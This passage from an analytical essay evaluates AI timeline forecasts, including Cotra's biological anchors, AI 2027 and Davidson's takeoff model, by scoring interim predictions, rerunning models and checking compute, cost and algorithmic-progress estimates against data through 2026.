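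As long as the two forecasters agree about how milestones are linked to TAI, no number of milestones can favor the bold forecaster by more than 2.5 to 1. That is the ratio of their probabilities for TAI by 2036 (0.45/0.18), and it applies whether TAI itself arrives by then or a milestone occurs that could happen only in a world where it does.

A second milestone of the same kind adds less than the first. After the first, the forecasters are at 47% and 77%, so they put the second at 48% and 66%. If it happens, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.37 and reaches 2.1 to 1. This assumes the two milestones are independent once we know which world we are in. If the second is the first in another form, as when one model passes two similar exams, it adds nothing.

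It may also be unclear whether a milestone has happened. If the cautious forecaster thinks it only 70% likely that it has, she should take a weighted average of the two outcomes in the table, 0.7 × 47% + 0.3 × 5%, and move to 34%.

Real forecasts rarely give explicit likelihoods for a milestone, such as 0.8 and 0.2. Graders can instead score any smaller predictions the forecaster wrote down, rerun the forecaster's model with what has since happened, or simulate many futures and keep the ones that match events so far.

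### Scoring what forecasters wrote down

Predictions written down in advance are the most reliable evidence, because nobody can adjust them later. They can also expose a specific error. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a badly wrong prediction about AI's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The author had expected the 50% time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that take little effort or money to check than on a standard set of tasks. It turned out to be around twenty times longer, and he considers more than a hundred times plausible.

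This is much more useful than admitting that AI went faster than expected, because it identifies which number was wrong. But it still has to be linked to timelines. In the same post, the estimated horizon on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work is two or three times shorter than on the standard set. How far forecasters should bring their dates forward because of the miss depends on how much of AI research is easy to check.

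A good score on interim predictions may be only weak evidence for a forecaster's TAI date. Two forecasters could publish the same projection of chip prices while one believes that training TAI needs 10^31 FLOP and the other believes it needs 10^38, which are about the medians for Cotra's short and long horizons. Their dates would be decades apart. If chip prices then follow the projection exactly, both forecasters get a perfect score and the grader has learned nothing about which date to believe.

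The method works best for forecasts with many dated details. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, contains many. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* to estimate that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. The 2020 and 2021 reports contain far fewer dated details.

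### Rerunning the old model

If a forecast came from an explicit model, a grader can replace the model's assumptions about the intervening years with what happened and see what date the model then gives, as in a later rerun of Davidson's model of AI takeoff. This separates errors in the model's inputs from errors in how its structure turns them into a date.

In a hypothetical model, TAI needs 10^34 FLOP. A developer can afford 10^24 FLOP in 2020, and that amount grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so the model forecasts TAI in 2040. In 2026, the affordable amount is 10^28 rather than the projected 10^27. If the grader updates the amount but keeps the old growth rate, six orders of magnitude remain and the forecast moves to 2038. If she also updates the growth rate to the two thirds of an order of magnitude a year observed since 2020, the forecast moves to 2035.

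Both reruns use "observed inputs", but their results differ by three years because one extends the observations into the future. Neither tests the 10^34 figure, the part of the model people disagree about most.

A rerun also produces a new forecast, and it would be a mistake to score the original forecaster on it, because she was responsible for her inputs as well as her model's structure. If the corrected model gives an excellent date, she deserves credit for the structure, but a funder who relied on her forecast in 2020 had only the uncorrected date.

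### Keeping the futures that match

The third method needs a model that can simulate many futures. Each run draws values for the uncertain quantities, such as how much faster research goes with better AI, and produces a history of AI progress. When an observation comes in, the grader discards every run that contradicts it. The surviving runs give the updated forecast. The share of runs that survive is the probability the model had assigned to the observation, and the grader uses that probability to score the model.

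The AI Futures Project used this method in November 2026. Its simulation, the AI Futures Model, had produced a set of forecasts that August. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the next big step is an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The three forecasters' median dates for it were November 2027 (Daniel Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). They anchored the model in three ways, using time horizons, the speed-up AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness.

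METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use.

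METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmark results into one score. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

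Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from these figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone was speeding progress up to 1.7 times its historical pace. A rough calculation gives the same answer. A pace of 1.9 times the historical one is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which brings the pace to about 1.7.

Even in the most aggressive set of their simulations, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would have matched the result. That set was less than three months old. For comparison, the group reproduced the rough path of *AI 2027* in the model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that the reproduction reaches 1.7 in about April 2027, so Anthropic was roughly five months ahead of a scenario that many readers had considered extreme.

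Lifland and colleagues then forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They place this milestone at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They checked the filtered simulation against several simpler methods.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulated futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
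| Straight-line growth in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| A toy model by Davidson, if software progress alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |

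The filtered date is the earliest, partly because the simulation lets automation speed up further automation. It also depends on what else the runs must match. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most runs that reach 1.7 in November climb faster than that.

All the authors concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

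### What a 4% event does to a model

If a forecaster gives an event a probability below 4% and it happens, the log penalty is more than 3.2. If a rival had given the same event 40%, the likelihood ratio would favour the rival by more than 10 to 1. By comparison, six years without TAI favoured a very cautious forecast over a very bold one by only 1.4 to 1.

But someone must actually have made the rival forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found METR's conclusions unsurprising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he argues that anyone who made a major update had made a mistake earlier. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, while an Anthropic document from six weeks before put it at 1.5 or more. A grader can use Greenblatt's range as a prediction, but can't score Mowshowitz's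 lack of surprise unless he published a probability beforehand. Mowshowitz's argument is also too strong as a general rule, because the cautious forecaster in the worked example made a major update without having made an earlier mistake.

One weakness of the filter is that it assumes the model is right. It keeps the runs whose unusual settings let the old simulation reproduce the observation, then uses those runs to forecast what comes next. Suppose Kokotajlo had allowed a 5% chance that the model's structure was wrong in a way that gave a speed-up of 1.7 a 50% chance. After the observation, that 5% should rise to about 40%, because 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038. The less likely the observation was under the model, the less reason there is to rely on the surviving runs.

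Lifland and colleagues kept the old parameter distributions for the filtered forecast, but then looked for reasons why the model had been wrong. They called that analysis highly preliminary. The simpler methods in the table are a partial safeguard, but the straight-line method is a simplified version of the same model, and agreement between methods had also been reassuring in August.

### An observation that outsiders cannot fully check

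A speed-up of 1.7 is inferred from an estimate and a guess, and outsiders can check only part of that inference. They can see the curve behind the 1.9, but they have much less evidence for the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

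*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate from the curve ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR had two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's models may have trailed the frontier in 2025 and then caught up, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth, or other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. If the estimate is 1.4 and AI is still responsible for 80% of the increase above 1, AI's own contribution is only 1.3.

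The shape of the curve also matters. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong replotted the public graph and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. Globaia relays a related point from writers at the newsletter Scheme. If the pace rose once and then holds steady, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth. METR's data are not yet enough to tell which is happening.

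In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the update but not its conclusion, and puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. This seems a reasonable response to an observation that is probably real but of uncertain size. The case for *some* acceleration is good, since even the lowest estimate is above 1. The case for the February 2027 median is much weaker, because that date requires AI's contribution to be close to 1.7 and the surviving simulations to be right about what follows.

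### Linked to what?

The same observation can be stronger evidence for one event than for another. For example, in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence for an *intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating after that automation.

An explosion requires a three-step loop in which better models supply more research labour, the extra labour produces more effective research, and that research produces better models. Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to believe. The second is less clear, because researchers need computers to run their experiments. A doubling of the pace rules out the most severe version of that bottleneck, but a shortage of computation could still slow research later.

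Inferring what researchers can do from benchmark scores also requires assumptions. Cotra sets out a chain of them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She now works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. She measures overall progress as growth in *effective compute*, the number of training operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If effective compute grows twice as fast as before while the number of training operations keeps to its old trend, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. She uses a range of two to three times.

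Better algorithms require both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

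The result depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If progress instead rose with labour to the power 0.7, doubling it would take 2.7 times the labour and tripling it 4.8 times. This doesn't make Cotra's guess unreasonable, and the staff reports give it some independent support. But TAI, as she defined it in 2020, is several steps beyond fast AI research, which would still have to lead to systems that could multiply world growth by ten.

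### Dawid's principle

In *Statistical Theory: The Prequential Approach* (1984), A. Philip Dawid introduced a general way to judge a forecaster over a series of results. "Prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential", because the forecaster gives a probability for each outcome after seeing the previous ones. *Prequential probability* (2009) states that a judge should use only the forecasts and the outcomes, and ignore the strategy that produced the forecasts.

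Weather forecasting shows the appeal of judging forecasts by their record. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) recounts Dawid's example of a forecaster in Chicago who issued 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976. Someone who knows no meteorology can see from the record that they were well calibrated. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) explains that outcomes that might have happened but didn't are also irrelevant to the evaluation.

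With the log score, the penalties simply add up:

total penalty = −ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − ln p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the outcomes in order, and each probability is conditional on the earlier outcomes. The total equals minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the whole record. This handles overlapping milestones without a separate correction. A forecaster who has seen a model pass one exam will give a high probability to its passing a similar one, so the second pass adds little to her total and gives her rivals little advantage.

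Applied to Cotra's report, the principle would exclude some popular arguments. The grade would depend only on her probabilities and the results, not on whether it was silly to treat the average ancestor as a nematode worm. Her report is hard to grade this way because she published one large forecast in 2020 and no series of next-step forecasts. The AI Futures Project is much easier to judge because it intends to update its forecasts regularly. The 4% goes on its record as one bad result, and the forecasts of November 2026 will be judged on what follows.

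A strict reading of the principle also rules out reruns, because a rerun uses the forecaster's strategy to produce forecasts she never issued. Dawid's own method for choosing between models is more permissive. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes it as turning each model into a forecasting system that predicts every outcome from the earlier ones, then selecting the model with the smallest accumulated error. By that standard, a rerun is fair if the model was complete beforehand and produces its probabilities mechanically, without using the results it is predicting. A judge's impression of what Cotra would have said in 2020 does not meet that standard. Dawid calls the principle "a rather vague principle" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), and it won't settle every borderline case.

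### Probabilities supplied afterwards

The main objection to grading the 2020 and 2021 reports by milestones is that they mostly didn't give probabilities for them. A judge therefore has to supply the probabilities already knowing what happened.

The judge's choices can change which forecaster wins. In the worked example, the bold forecaster won by 1.5 to 1 because the judge assigned both forecasters a 0.2 chance of the milestone if TAI doesn't arrive by 2036. Suppose a second judge, using the same TAI forecasts and the same milestone, decides that the cautious forecaster must have expected impressive AI well before TAI. This judge assigns the cautious forecaster a 0.9 chance of the milestone if TAI arrives by 2036 and 0.6 if it doesn't, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The cautious forecaster's overall chance of the milestone is then 65%, against the bold forecaster's 47%, so she wins by 1.4 to 1.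 Her probability of TAI by 2036 should also rise only from 18% to 25%.

Projections without error bars create a similar problem, because the judge has to choose the error bars herself, and her choice can make the same miss look serious or trivial. Suppose a report projected a figure that was ten times too low, and a rival got it exactly right. If the judge assumes that both forecasters meant a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the rival wins by 7.4 to 1. If she assumes a full order of magnitude, the rival wins by only 1.6 to 1.

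Someone who draws up the list of milestones in 2026 will naturally think of what made headlines, such as the famous theorems, and forget the things that people expected by 2026 but that did not happen. METR's estimate is also hard to use against Cotra's report, because the formula for F(t) has no term for AI speeding up AI research, so a judge would have to invent the probability that Cotra gave it.

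When a forecast lacks interim milestones, it helps a good deal if someone supplies them before the outcome is known. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but expresses regret that it came without intermediate ones. The post then describes what would have to happen through 2027 for the prediction to be likely. These milestones come from a critic who thinks the prediction will fail, not from Anthropic. But he couldn't fit them to the outcome, and Anthropic could object to them while the question was open.

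It is too late to do that for the 2020 and 2021 reports. A judge can still try several sets of probabilities and report only the verdicts that hold under all of them. She can also favour milestones that already appear in a forecaster's model, because they leave her less to invent. Cotra's report has three, in its projections of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. The judge would still have to decide how large an error each projection allowed, but F(t) already links the projections to TAI.

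## Compute, cost and algorithmic progress since 2020

Cotra forecast spending, compute prices and algorithmic progress as either 2025 figures or yearly rates, so a grader can check them in 2026. Nobody can check Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model until someone trains one.

| Input | Cotra's forecast in 2020 | Outcome, from Epoch AI's data | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
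| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | About $490 million in 2025 | Developers rarely publish costs |
| Price of computation | 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, growing 1.3× a year | About 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, growing 1.5× a year since 2023 | The level comes from one model, the rate from about three years |
| Length of training runs | None | Growing 1.4× a year since 2020 | 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5× |
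| Algorithmic progress | 1.2× to 1.4× a year | About 3× a year | Other estimates run from 1.3× to 60× |

### A billion dollars for one run

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the explanation in Cotra's report for its figure of a $1 billion training run by 2025. The largest published runs had cost around $1 million, so spending would have to double about every six months. Cotra thought this matched the recent pace and that companies such as Google could afford it. She also thought several companies were excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that produced little beyond promising research results.

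The largest known training run of 2025 produced xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated the run's cost in two ways and got a median of $490 million both times. One method spreads the price of the chips over their useful life, charges the run for its share and adds the electricity. Electricity adds only $25–62 million (310 gigawatt-hours at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour), so this estimate depends mostly on how fast one assumes the chips lose value.

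Cotra's figure was too high by a factor of two, or slightly more after adjusting for inflation, since she used 2020 dollars. As of July 2026, no billion-dollar training run had been recorded. On Poleg's dashboard of Epoch AI's cost estimates, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

She arguably did better than this. The cost data cover only some models, and her forecast included runs that developers don't disclose. F(t) also depends on what a developer could afford, which may be more than anyone chose to spend on one model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That budget also has to cover experiments and customers' use of the models, but a company with that much money could pay for a billion-dollar run.

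A factor-of-two error is small for a forecast that spending would rise a thousandfold in five years. In 2022, superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected spending to reach only about $35 million by the end of 2024.

Cotra projected much slower growth in training spending after 2025. She guessed that an AI company could raise hundreds of billions of dollars for a transformative project by 2040, and that the final training run would take between a tenth and a half of the total. This suggested that the run would cost about $100 billion, and that spending would double about every two years from 2025, or grow 1.4× a year. She also capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output, based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. It is too early to grade this projection. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising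 3.5× a year, but most of the data behind that trend come from the years when Cotra also expected fast growth.

### What a dollar buys

In 2020 Cotra's model assumed that a dollar would buy 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train. At a cost of $490 million, that is about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so her assumption was too pessimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

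She noticed the problem in 2022 and gave three reasons for it. Her reference chip was already being replaced by one that did two to three times as much per dollar. She had used public rental prices, but big companies pay two to three times less. And developers were now keeping their chips busy about half the time, while she had assumed a third. Together these corrections raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8×10^18, which is almost four times too high by the Grok 4 calculation.

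Hadshar reaches a different conclusion about the corrected figure. According to an Epoch AI estimate, the price of computation had already fallen by 2023 below what Cotra's corrected forecast implied for 2025. The conclusions probably differ because the calculations measure different things. A chip's price and top speed show how much computation a dollar could buy in ideal conditions, but in a real training run, chips are idle some of the time and money also goes to networking, cooling and power.

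Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, so that a dollar would buy 1.3 times as much each year. Epoch AI's latest figure is 1.49 times a year since 2023, after inflation. Performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years that include one such jump are weak evidence about the next twenty, and people doubted Cotra's long-run forecast most. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, an essay from February 2022, objected that a 2.5-year halving time was too optimistic for a fifty-year projection. Cotra also had doubts about the period after 2040, and thought her hardware forecasts were the numbers in the report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed any hardware experts.

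Cotra's errors in spending and price almost cancel. A billion dollars at 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 4×10^26 FLOP, and the largest known run used 5×10^26. In the notation of F(t), her A(2025) was within about 25% of the actual value, which had grown more than a thousandfold since GPT-3. Some of this accuracy is luck, but it matters because A(t) is the quantity the model uses.

### Longer runs

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 review of Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten, lists the length of training runs as something Cotra ignored. Epoch AI finds that the time developers spend training their largest language models has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in computation since 2018.

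Her model already accounts for run length. Its spending figure covers a whole run at rental prices, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. Length would need to be counted separately only if "spending" meant the value of the data centre.

The length of training runs matters when extrapolating compute growth. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, partly because runs have become longer. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did not compensate with more chips, growth would drop to between 3× and 4× a year.

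### One study of image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main components of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that recognise objects in photographs. They trained newer programs to match the accuracy that a program called AlexNet had reached in 2012 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The most efficient one, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. A curve fitted to all six data points showed the required computation halving about every 16 months, which is a 1.7× gain in efficiency per year.

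Cotra had a little more evidence. The same study found a halving time of 13 months over 21 years for software that solves a type of planning problem. A 2013 review by Katja Grace covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning. Cotra did not examine the review in detail and relied on a summary by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought it was consistent with halving times anywhere from 13 to 36 months.

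Then she adjusted the numbers towards slower progress, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark such as ImageNet, but not on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, because none exists yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She settled on a halving time of two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and three and a half for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total improvement by 2100, from two orders of magnitude for the anchors that require the least compute to five for evolution.

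Epoch AI's usual estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3× a year. That compounds to a factor of about 700 over six years, compared with a factor of 8 under Cotra's two-year halving time. If the 3× estimate is right, algorithms have already improved by more than she allowed for the whole century under the short-horizon anchor, and by nearly as much as she allowed under the medium-horizon anchor.

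Astral Codex Ten attributes her error to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where people have already found the simple improvements, and hard ones at the frontier. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Her first reason for adjusting therefore seems backwards, since progress on the narrow benchmark was slower than progress at the frontier. But most of the error came from the data she had. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the study's 1.7× and Epoch AI's 3× accounts for about 70% of the distance between her typical 1.3× and 3×, and her adjustment accounts for about 30%.

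She told readers how thin the evidence was and invited them to change the number. Before the outcome was known, the blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes, complained that this forecast relied on one paper about ImageNet, although his main objection was about chip prices.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

Alexander's review compares Cotra's growth rates with Epoch AI's data. The main lines are these:

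| Growth per year | Cotra | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for the largest run | 1.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute (the product) | 2.4× | 10.7× |

Cotra's 1.8× is the product of 1.4× for spending and 1.3× for price. The review gives 3.6× as the yearly improvement in AI that Cotra and Davidson expected, but this looks like a mistake. In the same comparison, 3.6× is Epoch AI's figure for computation alone, and the total for Cotra and Davidson would be 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.4×.

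The difference matters a lot over a long period. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's distribution for TAI is about twelve orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the gap closes after 12/log₁₀(g) years. Counting from 2020:

- At 2.4× a year, it closes around 2052.
- At 3.6×, around 2042.
- At 10.7×, around 2032.

A forecaster who expected 3.6× would have had a median in the early 2040s, so the slip hides about ten years of the disagreement.

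Correcting only the algorithmic factor, from 1.3× to 3×, brings the date to about 2036. Correcting only the computation, from 1.8× to 3.6×, brings it to about 2038. By the review's own numbers, the two inputs contributed roughly equally to the forecast's error, although Alexander attributes its failure to algorithmic progress.

In the computation line, the review also mistakenly compares Cotra's forecast for the late 2020s and 2030s with data from the early 2020s. The 1.4× rate for spending is her projection for the years after 2025. Until then, she projected that spending would grow 4× a year, which with cheaper chips makes about 5× a year for computation. Epoch AI measures about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. She may turn out to be wrong about the later period, and companies' current spending suggests she will be, but a grader can't count that as an error yet.

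The simple calculation therefore reproduces her median of about 2052 partly by accident. In her actual model, growth is faster than 2.4× a year at first, then slows when spending reaches its cap and the algorithmic gains reach their ceilings.

### Crox's rerun

In 2023 Davidson published a model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating a fraction of economic tasks to automating all of them. It builds on Cotra's framework and adds a feedback loop in which AI that does some of the research speeds up the rest. It forecasts the date of full automation, when AI could do every task people did for pay in 2020, at a competitive price and with no more than a year of adjustment. With Davidson's settings, that date is around 2040. John Crox reran the model in 2025, and Astral Codex Ten uses Crox's work for its comparison.

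Crox made two changes. First, he replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's estimates, which raised the growth in effective compute from about 2.5× to about 12× a year (4× to 5× for computation and 3× for algorithms).

Crox's other change was to re-estimate the compute needed for full automation from what AI could already do. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that they had taken about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from the 2024 systems, that puts full automation at about 2×10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's original setting of 10^36.

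| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | About 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The headline date of "around 2030" is the mean of three scenarios that Crox wrote outside the simulation, with growth rates he set by hand. In the central scenario, growth slows after 2025 because of the cost of ever larger data centres. The aggressive scenario reaches full automation in 2026, the central one in 2027–28 and the conservative one in 2035.

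Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date in Davidson's model by five or six years, to late 2034. The rest of the move, to 2030, depends on the 2.5% share, which Crox found hard to ground in evidence. He thought anything from 1% to 10% plausible, and warned that the true share could lie outside that range. Alexander therefore credits the data with too much when he says the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Lowering the requirement also differs from updating the growth rates, because no measurement since 2020 has settled what the requirement is. As evidence about Davidson's inputs, the rerun supports the move to 2034 quite well, but it supports the move to 2030 only for someone who shares Crox's judgement about automation.

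### Three times a year, or sixty

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so the 3× estimate deserves more suspicion than the other outcomes. It is based on a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on language models released between 2012 and 2023. They counted only progress in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

Some people think this is far too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of post-training. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls by 16× a year on the median line and by 60× a year on a weighted average of the lines. The author expects about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

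An interval that wide is a reason to be cautious about the method, which is sensitive to the choice of models. If the first model to reach some level used compute wastefully, the next competent one will look like a huge advance. A more important problem for grading Cotra is that the analysis measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how little compute a developer needs to repeat what someone else has already done. Repeating is easier, in part because small models can learn from the output of existing larger ones. For F(t), we need the compute required to train a transformative model for the first time, when there is no larger model to learn from.

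A rate of 60× a year since 2020 would also imply too much progress. Even with Cotra's slow growth in computation, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude would have closed by about the end of 2025. Either the rate doesn't apply to the first system of its kind, or progress reached that rate only very recently, or TAI needs far more computation than Cotra thought.

The opposite criticism is that even 3× is too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that much of this progress comes from improvements whose benefit depends on scale. The main example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design around 2018. Suppose the Transformer was N times as efficient as the older design at the scale of 2018, and 10N times at the scale of 2025. The usual method would credit researchers with a tenfold improvement over those seven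 years, or 1.4× a year, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) provides some experimental support for the idea that algorithmic gains can depend on scale. Josephson's team added several known improvements to a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and measured how much computation each saved. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 3.5. Published estimates of the Transformer's savings range from a factor of 10 to 50, but only in large models. Because the team tested one small model and judged it by how well it predicted text, the experiment is weaker evidence of how much gains depend on scale.

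For grading Cotra's forecast, an algorithmic progress rate of 3× a year is probably too high, though nobody has recalculated it from a 2020 baseline. She defined the compute requirement for TAI by the methods of 2020, which already included the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale, and a transformative model would be large enough to get the full gain, but this does not lower the requirement below what she assumed. A 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and its training data does count, because it came later and matters most for large models.

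*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, have added up to less than a factor of ten since 2018. A factor of ten over that period would be about 1.3× a year, the same as Cotra's number. The essay comes from someone who admits to having no experience training language models, and it leaves out better training data, which certainly reduces the computation a developer needs.

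The same essay gives an example that includes gains from better data. Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat matches GPT-2 for $73, where OpenAI paid about $43,000 in 2019. The essay splits this 600-fold drop into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for fuller use of the chips and 8 for better data. Cotra's model counts chip use under price, so algorithms and data together give a factor of 40 in seven years, or 1.7× a year. The split is a rough guess, and a model as small as GPT-2 would not show any gains that appear only at large scale. I would treat 1.7× as near the bottom of the range that suits Cotra's model and 3× as near the top.

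The next table shows when the twelve-order gap closes under each estimate. In the middle columns, computation grows at a constant rate. In the last column, it grows 3.6× a year until 2030 and 1.34× a year after that. Growth slows because spending that rises 3.5× a year from Grok 4's $490 million would reach about 1% of American output, Cotra's cap, in roughly five years. After that, only cheaper chips and economic growth would add computation.

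| Algorithmic progress per year | Computation at 1.8× | Computation at 3.6× | 3.6× until 2030, then 1.34× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 2052 | 2038 | 2052 |
| 1.7× | 2045 | 2035 | 2042 |
| 3× | 2036 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 16× | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 60× | 2026 | 2025 | 2025 |

With a cap on spending, the date depends almost entirely on the algorithmic factor. At Cotra's 1.3×, the faster growth in computation up to 2030 makes no difference to the date, because growth after the cap is so slow. At 3×, the gap has nearly closed before the cap matters.

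She therefore underestimated algorithmic progress on any definition that suits her model, but the size of the error is uncertain. Over six years, the difference between 1.3× and 1.7× compounds to a factor of about 5, and the difference between 1.3× and 3× to about 150, so she was off by two orders of magnitude only under the 3× estimate. In the last column, these errors correspond to 10 and 19 years. Even the smaller one is well above her error on A(2025), so algorithmic progress is her worst input under either estimate.

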